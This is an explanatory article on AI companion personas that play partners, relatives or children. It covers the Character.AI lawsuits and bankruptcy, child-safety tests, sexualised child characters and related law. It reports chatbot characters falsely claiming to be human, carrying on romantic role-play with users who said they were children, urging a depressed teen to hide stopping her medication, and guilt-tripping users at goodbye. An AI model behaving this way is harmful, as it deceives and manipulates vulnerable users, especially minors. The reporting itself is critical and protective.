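# AI systems that play children, spouses and relatives: ethics and safety

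## What it means for an AI system to play a child, a spouse or a relative

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, and with suitable instructions it will write in the voice of almost anyone. People use this to create a chatbot girlfriend, husband, mother or grandchild, or a stand-in for a relative who has died. Some care homes and training courses use artificial children. The character a model plays, with its name, history, traits and manner of speech, is its persona. A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, is a service whose main purpose is ongoing emotional or romantic conversation with a persona. General assistants such as ChatGPT can play the same roles when a user asks.

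These roles raise questions that the role of a pirate mostly does not. A spouse, parent or child has a special hold on a person's affection and time, and some personas copy people who really lived. A more technical worry is that playing a part may change how truthfully and safely the model behaves.

### How a model takes on a persona

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the underlying model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where each w is a token (a word or a piece of one). Given the tokens so far, called the context, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program draws one, adds it to the context and repeats. The context usually supplies the persona. If it begins with a description of a character, the most likely continuation is whatever that character would plausibly say.

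Suppose a company wants its app to play a grandmother. A developer writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the app places before every conversation and that the user normally never sees. It describes Ruth, a patient 78-year-old retired baker who likes crosswords and calls people "love". A user types that she is nervous about her driving test on Thursday. The app joins the prompt and the message into a single text, and the model continues it with a reply that suits Ruth, perhaps comforting the user and mentioning the three driving tests Ruth failed herself. The model made up those failed tests, which weren't in the prompt, because they fit the character.

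Memory works in much the same way. After Wednesday's conversation, the app saves a note about the driving test in a database, since the model itself retains nothing. On Friday the app searches its notes and puts the relevant one into the context, and Ruth asks how the test went. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a research imitation of Character.AI with the same design. They collected the 500 most popular characters from a third-party directory and used one OpenAI model to write a backstory and some typical scenes for each. A second OpenAI model ran the conversations, drawing on a store of long-term memories.

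Commercial apps add many features to text chat. *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025), an interview about Samia Firmino's study of more than 100 companions, describes apps that let users choose a companion's skin tone, hair and temperament. The companions can start conversations, send voice notes and "selfies", and receive virtual flowers.

The other route is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A developer would gather many conversations in Ruth's voice and use them to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Deng and colleagues report that this gives a more faithful character but takes too much data and computation for characters that users make up in a few minutes. Prompting was already the predominant method in the research that *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024) reviews.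 The choice of method matters for safety because deleting the system prompt removes a prompted Ruth, while fine-tuning leaves her, or some trace of her, in the model for whoever uses it next.

A model with no system prompt still has a default character of sorts, because companies train their models to be a helpful, polite assistant when no other role is set. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, describes an industry-wide priority on "persona" or "character" training, in which developers fine-tune the tone of general chatbots to make them more appealing. So a user of an ordinary assistant is also talking to a persona, but its maker has put far more effort into its honesty and caution than Ruth's creator put into hers.

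Breaking character means dropping the persona to speak as an AI system. If the user reports chest pains, a system that stays in character as Ruth might suggest sitting down with a cup of tea. A safe system breaks character and tells the user to call an ambulance. Deng and colleagues treat putting the user's safety before consistency of persona as the core design principle of such apps. Deciding when to break character is harder with emotional dependence than in an emergency. Emotional dependence is a reliance on the chatbot that the user finds hard to reduce or that displaces human relationships. It builds up over weeks, and there may be no single message at which the system obviously ought to break character.

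### Who plays whom, and for whom

Reports about "children and chatbots" conflate two different situations. In one, the model plays a child persona, meaning one that the app or the user presents as under 18, and the user may well be an adult. In the other, the user is a child, and the model may be playing an adult. A safeguard for one situation may not help in the other. For example, checking users' ages keeps a fourteen-year-old away from a simulated boyfriend, but it does not stop an adult from talking to a child persona. Similarly, a ban on child personas does not stop the fourteen-year-old from talking to the simulated boyfriend.

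Firmino told the apps she studied that she was a child. This made her a simulated child user, which is an adult or a program that poses as a child to test a chatbot. The model receives the same text that a real child might send, so the test provides evidence of how the model behaves, but no direct evidence of how its replies would affect a real child.

Personas also differ in whether they copy a real person. Ruth is invented, but Character.AI's personas include celebrities as well as fictional people and anime figures, as Robb notes in a presentation on AI companions. A character with an invented name can easily copy someone too, for example by having a real woman's face. JCOTS cites a study of more than 400 companion apps that let users generate characters from real people's likenesses, without restrictions on nonconsensual intimate imagery. A griefbot is designed to imitate a particular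 dead person, whether it speaks as that person or only about them.

| Example | Persona | User | Does the persona copy a real person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult chats with Ruth, the retired baker | Adult | Adult | No |
| A 15-year-old has a simulated romance with an adult anime character | Adult | Child | No |
| A 15-year-old chats with an imitation of a famous singer | Adult | Child | Yes, living |
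| A care-home resident talks to a doll that plays a small child | Child | Adult | No |
| A widow talks to a griefbot of her husband | Adult | Adult | Yes, dead |
| Parents talk to a recreation of the young daughter they lost | Child | Adult | Yes, dead |

### Whose interests are at stake

The first person to consider is the user, who reads what the system writes and may gain comfort, grow dependent or act on bad advice. The user is also bereaved in the last two rows of the table, and in the fourth row may not understand that the child is a machine.

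A person whom a persona depicts has a different kind of interest, in consent, privacy and reputation. A living singer can object to what a chatbot says in her name, at least if she learns of it, but a dead husband cannot. Whether he still has interests that anyone could violate is both a philosophical and a legal question.

These systems may also affect people who take no part in the conversation. A dead husband's sister may find a griefbot of him unbearable, and a user with a simulated wife may also have a real wife. Firmino makes a broader claim. She reports that about 28% of companion apps feature hyper-feminised characters for romance or sex, while only about 1% offer a male counterpart, and argues that this teaches boys a distorted view of women. Sexualised child personas raise a similar worry about children who never use the app. Both arguments depend on the app changing how users treat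 other people, which a count of characters cannot show.

The last group is the easiest to overlook: later users of a model whose behaviour has shifted. A system prompt affects the conversation it belongs to. Fine-tuning affects every later conversation with those weights, including ones about tax or medicine in which no grandmother appears. (A model can also slide away from its default character in the course of one long conversation, which researchers call persona drift, but there the person exposed is the current user.)

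### The role-play view

Shanahan and colleagues think it is the wrong question to ask whether anything about the model makes Ruth sincere or dishonest when she writes that she has missed the user. On their view, a chatbot built on a language model is always playing a part, or "role-play all the way down". The hidden prompt sets a scene and describes a character, and the model continues the script in the way its training text makes plausible. The character can have beliefs and wishes in the sense that a character in a play has them, but the model has none of its own, and no authentic voice that a clever user could bring out.

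They also correct the comparison with an actor. An actor studies one part and commits to it, whereas a language model behaves more like an improviser whose character is still open. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot generates answers that agree with its earlier ones without ever picking an object. If the player has it generate the final answer again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, if the reply about Ruth's three failed driving tests were generated again, it may say that she passed the first time.

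The view also explains declarations of love that no developer intended. In February 2023, users reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had professed love for them. Shanahan and colleagues point out that novels and screenplays are full of love triangles, so a conversation that leans that way can lead the model to play the rejected lover. The user may cause this unintentionally, since each new message adds to the brief description in the prompt and can eventually override it.

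The paper assumes, without arguing the point at length, that there is "no-one at home" in the machine. It also limits its discussion to base models, which have not been fine-tuned after their initial training. It calls the effect of later training on the metaphor unclear and allows that the distinction between the model and its characters may start to break down. Nearly all commercial chatbots have been fine-tuned, so applying the view to a companion app in 2026 goes beyond the paper's argument, though it is a natural extension.

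Even if the view is right, it does not say how Ruth affects the person who talks to her, because a user only has to read the words to be affected by them. Shanahan and colleagues themselves warn that a naive or vulnerable user who believes a chatbot has human feelings could be emotionally manipulated. Deng and colleagues tried to measure the effects on users. They had 102 adults, all with earlier experience of companions, use their platform for seven days and then stop for a week, with questionnaires on depression at the start, the middle and the end. Participants who began without notable depression, loneliness or social anxiety stayed fairly stable. The more vulnerable ones felt short-term relief while they used the companion, but their moods fluctuated more, and some had worse depressive symptoms after they stopped. These results are evidence that no theory of the model's inner life could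 supply, but because every participant used a companion, the study cannot separate the companion's effect from changes these people would have had anyway.

The role-play view also does not settle how the model will behave. Shanahan and colleagues observe that a model with access to email or a bank account can do real damage while in character, and that it would be "little consolation" to a defrauded user that the model was only playing a role. If anything, their account makes the choice of role matter more. If the model is always playing some role, there is no honest assistant behind the simulated girlfriend to keep her truthful, so her honesty depends on whether training has built it into that character too.

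JCOTS describes a 2025 study in which researchers simulated teenagers in crisis and tested 25 chatbots. General assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots. But the products came from different companies, with different models and amounts of safety work, so the personas may explain only part of the gap. To isolate the effect of the personas, researchers would need to vary the persona while keeping the model the same.

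### How many people use companions

How many people use AI companions depends heavily on what counts as a companion. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 (*Americans and AI*, 2026). Only 4% used chatbots for companionship, and 10% used them for emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

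*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) covers a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In the survey, 33% had used AI as a companion, and those who had were lonelier on average. Gallup could not tell whether loneliness leads people to use chatbots or chatbots make them lonelier. In most countries, young people were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium than as either high or low.

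Estimates of how many American teenagers use AI companions vary widely, and most of the gap probably comes from the definition. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, based on a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families, reports that 72% had used one at least once. JCOTS cites a Pew survey from the same year in which only 9% of teenagers used Character.AI. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that Common Sense Media asked about "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", and included general tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. British evidence also suggests that the definition matters. According to JCOTS, the UK's AI Security Institute found that only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support did so with a chatbot marketed for companionship.

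Newer surveys of American children do not separate companions from other chatbots. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 77% of teenagers and nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds have used either, although the popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that, of the 9- to 17-year-olds who use AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it and 40% had practised conversations or social skills. Only 5% of all the children in that survey would turn to a chatbot first with a personal problem.

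The companies' own totals are larger and harder to interpret. Deng and colleagues cite more than 28 million monthly users for Character.AI and more than 30 million registered users for Replika, both from mid-2024. Registered users include people who signed up once and left. None of these figures counts only people whose chatbot plays a spouse, a parent or a child. Character.AI's teenage audience has also changed since the 9% figure, because the company closed open-ended chat to minors in November 2025.

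## Character.AI: relationship role-play with teenagers

Lawsuits, outside tests and a bankruptcy have produced more public evidence about how teenagers form relationships with personas on Character.AI than on any other service. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the company in 2021 after leaving Google, and opened the service to the public in September 2022. It accepted users aged 13 and over.

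### How users built characters and how the service kept them in role

Users created characters by naming them and describing their personalities, and could then publish them for others to use. By 2025 the site had about 18 million characters, according to *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), a study by the American parents' group ParentsTogether Action and the child-safety organisation Heat Initiative. When the researchers published a character of their own, it became available at once, and they saw no sign of a safety review. The site's characters included celebrities, fictional figures, and original boyfriends, teachers and therapists. A few imitated real children who had died, which a later section covers.

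The description worked much like Ruth's system prompt, and other features of the service reinforced the role. When the researchers took a break, many characters stayed in role and sent messages asking them to come back. Some celebrity characters sounded very much like the real person. Conversations had no time limit, and the characters answered every message.

Character.AI ran content filters on teenagers' accounts. In the conversations that ParentsTogether Action describes, the filters blocked individual messages, but the character then continued the same relationship. Such filters can catch a forbidden sentence but can't detect that a relationship has become harmful over several weeks.

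### The Setzer case

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its two founders and Google. She alleged that her son's mental health problems and death resulted from his conversations with a character based on *Game of Thrones*, with which he had a romantic and sexual relationship. According to legal filings summarised in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Judge rejects AI chatbots' free speech defense following teen's death*, he died moments after receiving a message from the character.

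Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists product liability, wrongful death, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress among the claims. Garcia (2025) later criticised the design of such apps in testimony before the US Senate, objecting to a memory feature that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

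The company asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, barred the claims just as it had barred similar ones against other media. When deciding a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers only whether the law could offer a remedy. A ruling therefore does not establish what the chatbot did to Setzer.

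On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report on Middle Tennessee State University's website. Futurism quotes her as writing that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She dismissed the emotional-distress claim but allowed the claims against Google over its alleged role in developing the technology.

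Conway left open whether free speech protections cover chatbots, so headlines announcing that a court had denied chatbots free speech overstated the ruling. She also found that the company could invoke its users' right to receive what the characters wrote, which might have become a strong defence later in the case.

Free-speech advocates still thought the judge was wrong. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the American civil-liberties group FIRE, calls her analysis of the constitutional issue cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling "misses the mark". Garcia's lawyers thought the speech argument was a distraction. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), they describe the core issue as whether the model is a defective product that foreseeably harms young people.

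Other families made similar complaints. One concerned a Texas teenager who reported harming himself at a character's urging. In another, a mother said the app had exposed her 11-year-old daughter to sexualised content for two years. State governments sued too. Kentucky's attorney general accuses the company of subjecting children to "an ill-planned, uncontrolled experiment" (quoted in Phillips, *The Ticker Tape*, 2026).

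The families' cases ended without a trial. Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) reports that Character.AI settled multiple lawsuits early in 2026, citing CNN's coverage of 7 January. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) also describes the case over the 14-year-old's death as settled. The settlement amounts are not public. No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused a death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling on speech.

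### Whether the chatbot caused the death

The public evidence also cannot establish whether Setzer would have lived if he had never used the app. Saved messages can show what a character wrote and when. But a message that arrives just before a death may have made a crisis worse, or a boy already in crisis may have turned to the character he felt closest to, and both may have happened in the same conversation.

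Collecting more cases does not solve this problem. Suppose, for illustration, that a million teenagers use an app and that five in every 100,000 people their age die by suicide each year. About 50 users would then die by suicide each year even if the app had no effect. To show that the app raised the risk, researchers would have to compare its users with similar teenagers who did not use it. Such teenagers are hard to find because companion users tend to be lonelier, as Gallup's survey found.

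A company with a million teenage users can be practically certain that some are suicidal, which makes it harder for the company to claim surprise when one of them is. It can decide in advance when a character should break role and direct a user to help, and transcripts can show whether the character did so. A company can be at fault for a bad response to a user in crisis even if nobody can prove that a better one would have saved the user's life, but a wrongful-death claim also requires that causal link.

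The company responded publicly to the suit by saying that it cared "deeply about the safety of our users" and wanted the service to be engaging and safe. It announced new safety features for teenagers in December 2024 and an optional weekly activity report for parents in March 2025. None of this addresses causation, and because of the settlements the company did not have to argue that question before a jury. The record makes it plausible that the relationship contributed to Setzer's death, but does not show how much.

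### The ParentsTogether test

The September 2025 study by ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative examined how characters treated users who said they were children. Adult researchers opened accounts for five simulated child users aged 12 to 15, including a lonely 13-year-old with autism and depression and a 14-year-old who had just moved to a new state. They registered each account with the user's stated age, except the 12-year-old's, which they registered as 13, the minimum. They also mentioned the age within the first five minutes of each conversation.

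For each simulated child, the researchers chose ten popular characters, each with at least 5,000 previous interactions, and talked to every one for 15 minutes. They then held longer conversations with the 26 of these 50 characters that offered ideas of their own and showed curiosity about the user. In about 50 hours they logged 669 harmful interactions, counting each reply from a character that contained harmful content as one interaction, whatever its length. Jenny Radesky, a developmental behavioural paediatrician at the University of Michigan, helped the researchers sort these replies into five categories.

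| Category | Harmful replies | Examples of what counted |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | Romantic or sexual role-play by adult characters, excessive praise, encouraging secrecy from parents |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | Claiming to be human, asking for more time together, expressing hurt at the user's absence |
| Violence, harm to self and harm to others | 98 | Threats, dangerous suggestions, offers of drugs or alcohol |
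| Mental health risks | 58 | Unqualified advice about treatment, remarks that damage self-esteem |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | Hateful language, failure to challenge stereotypes |

Some of these replies would be alarming in any setting. For example, one character advised the 13-year-old with depression to stop taking her prescribed medication and hide this from her parents. The safeguards sometimes worked. When the same simulated child tried to mention self-harm, the platform blocked her message and displayed a helpline. A homework-helper character also refused to buy alcohol for a 14-year-old.

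The total of 669 is much less informative than the individual transcripts. The first round consisted of 50 conversations of 15 minutes, or twelve and a half hours, so about three-quarters of the testing time went to characters the researchers had selected for being more responsive. The researchers raised the sensitive topics themselves in some conversations. The study doesn't give the total number of replies, so readers can't calculate what share was harmful. Its definitions are also broad. It counts "mimicking human connection" as emotional manipulation, although companion apps are designed to do that.

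There was no comparison group either. Running the same conversations from adult accounts would have shown whether the platform responded differently to users who said they were children, and running them on a general assistant would have given some idea of how much the personas mattered. As in Firmino's tests, no real child took part.

These objections don't affect the study's more basic finding that popular characters, available to teenagers, continued romantic relationships with users who had repeatedly said they were 12 or 14. Well-documented examples are enough to support that claim, and the researchers published their transcripts. The test doesn't measure how likely an ordinary teenager was to meet such a character, but it shows that the safeguards of mid-2025 failed even when the platform had the user's age.

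### Characters that claimed to be human

Radesky says in the study that almost every companion claimed to be real. A character presented as a therapist for autistic people told the 13-year-old that it was a real person with years of training. When the 15-year-old told an imitation of the American football player Patrick Mahomes that his mother had suggested it was an AI, the character denied it.

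Some Character.AI characters still claimed to be human after the company made changes for teenagers. In November 2026, Phillips, a law lecturer at the University of Leicester, asked several AI companions whether they were human. On Character.AI, a time traveller and an imitation of Oscar Wilde both said they were. On the app Nastia, one character described itself as not quite human, while another claimed to be "fully flesh and blood". Pi, a chatbot with no elaborate fictional role, replied that it was an AI. These were single exchanges, so they don't show how often characters claim to be human.

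The answers are what one would expect on the role-play view. Oscar Wilde was human, so a model playing him will plausibly say that he is, and few users will believe that Wilde himself is typing. A therapist character that claims to be human is more serious, since a frightened teenager may follow its advice because she thinks it comes from a trained person. An on-screen notice that the characters are artificial helps less if the character she trusts contradicts it. The safe response is to break character whenever a user sincerely asks whether the character is human, but a model can fail to tell a sincere question from one asked within the story.

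### The ban on open-ended chat and where teenagers went

In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. The company described the steps as "extraordinary" and in many respects "more conservative than our peers" (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, 2026). The ban met much of the study's main recommendation, which was to limit the service to verified adults.

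Some teenagers looked for replacements. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found Reddit threads full of young users asking for alternatives, and interviewed four developers of small companion or role-play apps. Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven in January 2026, said he was trying to capitalise on people leaving Character.AI, and gave the age of his core users as "16 to 25, give or take". Minh Luong said he gained OpenCharacter's first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. He had sold the app by June 2026, when he put its users at 100,000.

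These apps often had weaker protections than Character.AI, which the teenagers had left. Many of the platforms that the Bureau reviewed only asked users to tick a box to confirm their age, and some offered characters built around coercion or self-harm. Privacy could also be worse. Noé Campo, who built Seewa AI in three weeks, told users that their conversations were encrypted, but he could read all of them. Another developer, Rudolf Fancsiki, raised the minimum age on his app from 13 to 16, though he said that stronger age checks would only drive users away.

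The apps also share an incentive to keep people talking. The Bureau cites research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School (not the Character.AI founder), who analysed 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps, including Character.AI. He found that 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or hints that the user was missing out. In a follow-up study, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

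It is hard to judge from this evidence whether the ban made teenagers safer overall, because nobody has counted how many moved to smaller apps, stopped using companions or gave a false age. Seewa had fewer than 400 users when Campo spoke to the Bureau, a tiny number compared with the audience Character.AI gave up. The interviews show that a ban on one large platform pushes some young people towards worse ones, but not that most went there. This makes them a better argument for rules that also cover small apps than for letting Character.AI reopen its chats to minors.

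### The bankruptcy and the stored conversations

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, an American procedure that lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts or sells its assets. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blames "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warns it will wind the platform down if it cannot find a suitable buyer.

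*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company described its business in filings as unsustainable even without its legal costs. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026).

The company's assets in the sale included users' conversations, a possibility few can have considered when they confided in a character. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors. The data also included IP addresses, location information and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones,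 2026) describes a "therapist" character that promised a tester that anything shared would stay "just between you and me". Characters could not guarantee this because they had no control over what the company stored or sold.

The opening bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI selected it. Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash, under an agreement that did not restrict how it could use or pass on the data. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer confidential, but the judge required it to disclose the name of the backer, the New York investment firm Octave.

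Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. They argued that state law forbids selling users' personal information in this way, especially sensitive chats and chats that users wrote as minors, and that any buyer must provide the safeguards that state companion chatbot laws require. The company maintained that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a news summary by the anoni.net community.

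In late October the judge, Brendan Shannon, encouraged the company to consider a privacy ombudsman but did not require one. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he ordered the appointment on 17 November. The ombudsman is an independent expert who will advise the court on how a sale would affect users' privacy, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general quoted in *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

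Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a much higher bid, worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney won a separate $20 million licence to some of the company's technology, but not to the app or the chat histories. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, the company rejects the description of the deal as a sale to a data buyer. Chat histories will move with the platform so that existing users can keep their accounts and characters, but the buyer will not receive under-18 users' accounts or any data associated with them. Shannon has scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month if he approves.

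The exclusion meets much of the states' objection, but probably not all of it. Rijo (2026) points out in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* that the figure of 2.1 million counts only accounts whose users declared themselves under 18. Brinsa notes that the states told the court about inadequate age checks between 2022 and 2025, so many children's chats are probably in accounts marked as adult. The states also want to protect whatever people wrote while they were minors, but the company's promise covers "under-18 users", and someone who confided in a character at 15 in 2023 is 18 now. It is also unclear what will happen to the excluded accounts, since the announcement rules out transferring them but does not promise to delete them. In its October notice, the company reminded users that they could delete their accounts or download their data themselves.

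## Sexualised child characters on chatbot platforms

When an adult talks to a sexualised child character, there is often no real child in the conversation. This makes it harder to say who is harmed than in the Setzer case. The law also treats pictures of imaginary children very differently from words about them.

### Graphika's count

*Character Flaws* (López G., Siegel and McAweeney, 2025), written for the network-analysis company Graphika, covers five of the most visited sites for making and sharing characters: Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI. The researchers used search terms suited to each site, looked for characters active on 31 January 2025, and read the creators' descriptions. They did not talk to any of the sexualised child characters.

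Graphika reported more than 10,000 chatbots that portrayed sexualised minors or offered role-play about them. Nearly all came from Chub AI, where people share character cards, which are files describing a character for use with a language model. Graphika found 7,140 characters there under one label and around 4,000 under another, but does not state how many carried both, so the Chub AI total could be anywhere from about 7,100 to 11,100. The other four sites together had just over 100.

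These labels are good evidence of what the creators meant to offer, and at least on Chub AI, there are far too many of them to be a rare lapse in moderation. But they don't measure well how much people use the characters. Graphika reproduces pages for several characters, where the sites' own counters show between about 20,000 and 4.5 million chats. The highest figure is from JanitorAI, one of the four sites where Graphika found few such characters, so Chub AI may not host most of the conversations. The counters also don't show how many people were chatting, how old they were or what they wrote.

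The count may be too low because a search misses creators who avoid the obvious words. It may also be too high as a measure of working chatbots, because a card only describes a character and the model that plays it may refuse. Some cards were advertised as working with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which ban such content.

Searching for characters' ages would not give a better count, because teenage characters are common and most have nothing to do with sexual role-play. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Character.AI, found characters aged 13 to 17 in 28% of a general sample of descriptions. Only 16% of that sample gave any age, so the 28% must be a share of those descriptions, which is about one in 22 of the whole sample. Many of the site's users were also teenagers. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025), which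 collected more than 3 million characters, concluded that most of the site appeared to be relatively benign fan fiction. It too examined how people create characters, not how they use them.

### Chatbot sites with illegal images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to have them removed, found AI-generated abuse images displayed next to characters presented as children in part of a chatbot site. The site was on the open web and looked like a legal companion service. IWF's *‘Disturbing’ AI-generated child sexual abuse images found on hidden chatbot website* (2025) describes 17 reports from the site that its analysts confirmed between 1 June and 7 August 2025. The IWF put 94% of the imagery (probably 16 of the 17 reports) in the least severe of Britain's three legal categories, and 82% (probably 14 reports) showed children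 who appeared to be 11 to 13.

IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) adds that analysts have since found chatbot pages displaying images of confirmed victims of abuse. This directly harms those children, whatever one thinks of imaginary characters. The IWF's remit covers visual material, so it could not test whether the chatbots had generated the images, and it does not count text conversations.

According to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), the IWF received 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery in 2025, up from 193 in 2024, and some of the imagery came from companion sites. In October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. Neither figure separates chatbot sites from other sources, so the 17 reports are still the only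 count specific to chatbots, and they cover one site.

### American law

American law on abuse images rests mainly on the harm done to a child in making them. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban sexual images of real children even when the images were not legally obscene. In 1996 Congress also banned images that merely appeared to show a minor. The Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), reasoning that a virtual image records no crime and its production has no victims. The government argued that such images could encourage abusers, but the Court found the link too indirect and held that a mere tendency to encourage crime does not justify banning speech.

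Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003. One provision covers computer-generated images indistinguishable from pictures of a real child, and another covers obscene pictures of minors, including drawings and cartoons. Both apply only to visual depictions.

Text-only role-play therefore falls under general obscenity law. Under the test from *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest in sex by community standards, describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Prosecutors have won obscenity cases about text. In 2008 a federal appeals court upheld Dwight Whorley's convictions, some of which concerned text-only emails. In 2022 another appeals court upheld most of the convictions of Thomas Arthur, who ran a website of written stories about child sexual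 abuse.

Neither case involved a chatbot, and it is unclear what "the work as a whole" means in a conversation with no planned end. Where the model runs may also matter. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the private possession of obscene material at home, but later rulings do not extend that protection to sending or receiving it. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on *Stanley* to dismiss a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images, and the government appealed. On the judge's reasoning, role-play with a model on the user's own computer could be lawful even if receiving the same text from a company's server would be a crime.

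### British law and its pending changes

Britain bans far more pictures. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs of children and computer-made images that look like them. A 2009 law also makes it a crime to possess certain pornographic drawings, cartoons and computer-generated images of children, according to the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS). No real child needs to be involved, but neither law covers words.

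Prosecutors in England and Wales can use the Obscene Publications Act 1959 against text. The Act makes it a crime to publish, but not merely to possess, material that tends to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers. The leading case on private chat is *R v GS* (2012). Police had found nine logs of sexual fantasies about children on a man's computer. 5SAH's *The Obscene Publication Act and the Internet* (2012), an analysis by a barristers' chambers, calls the case the first attempt to use the Act against private one-to-one chat. The trial judge stopped the case and the prosecution appealed, according to Lord Justice Richards's judgment. The Court of Appeal held that sending text to a single recipient can count as publication, according to Inner Temple Library (2012). Prosecutors told The Register (2012) that the Act covers anything published online, "whether text, pictures or online chat".

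That recipient was a person, but a chatbot user sends the words to a program, which cannot be depraved or corrupted. The company might count as the publisher of its chatbot's replies, since a person reads them, but *R v GS* did not address that situation. A separate offence, possessing a "paedophile manual", does cover text, but only if it contains advice or guidance on abusing children.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a new offence of making, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence covers programs and online services, but the Act defines the output as photographs, photograph-like images and prohibited pictures, so a chatbot that produces only text falls outside it. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026. According to the government's factsheet, it targets people who optimise models to create abuse images, not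 developers whose models others misuse.

A second change concerns the Online Safety Act, which requires many internet services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. The law firm Osborne Clarke's briefing *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if users can talk only to it, it does not search multiple websites or databases and it does not generate pornography. The Act's duties for pornography services also exempt text-only content. The Act already covers characters that users publish for one another, because it treats AI-generated content that users share like any other user content.

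The 2026 Act lets ministers extend the online safety duties to more AI services. According to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), a consultation on how to use that power runs from 8 December 2026 to 26 January 2027, with regulations to follow in 2027. In a House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026), Baroness Kidron objected that the power covers only illegal content. If ministers use the power as proposed, companies will have to act on text-only role-play where the text is already criminal, but it is uncertain how much of this text the 1959 Act covers.

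### Canadian law and the EU ban

Canada's Criminal Code explicitly criminalises written material that advocates sexual activity with people under 18 and, since 2005, written material whose dominant characteristic is describing such activity for a sexual purpose. In *R v Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the law covers imaginary people as well as real ones, but exempted work that someone creates alone and keeps for private use. A saved log of sexual role-play with a child persona closely fits the Code's definition. The exception would probably not protect the user, because the model wrote half the text and the company normally keeps a copy.

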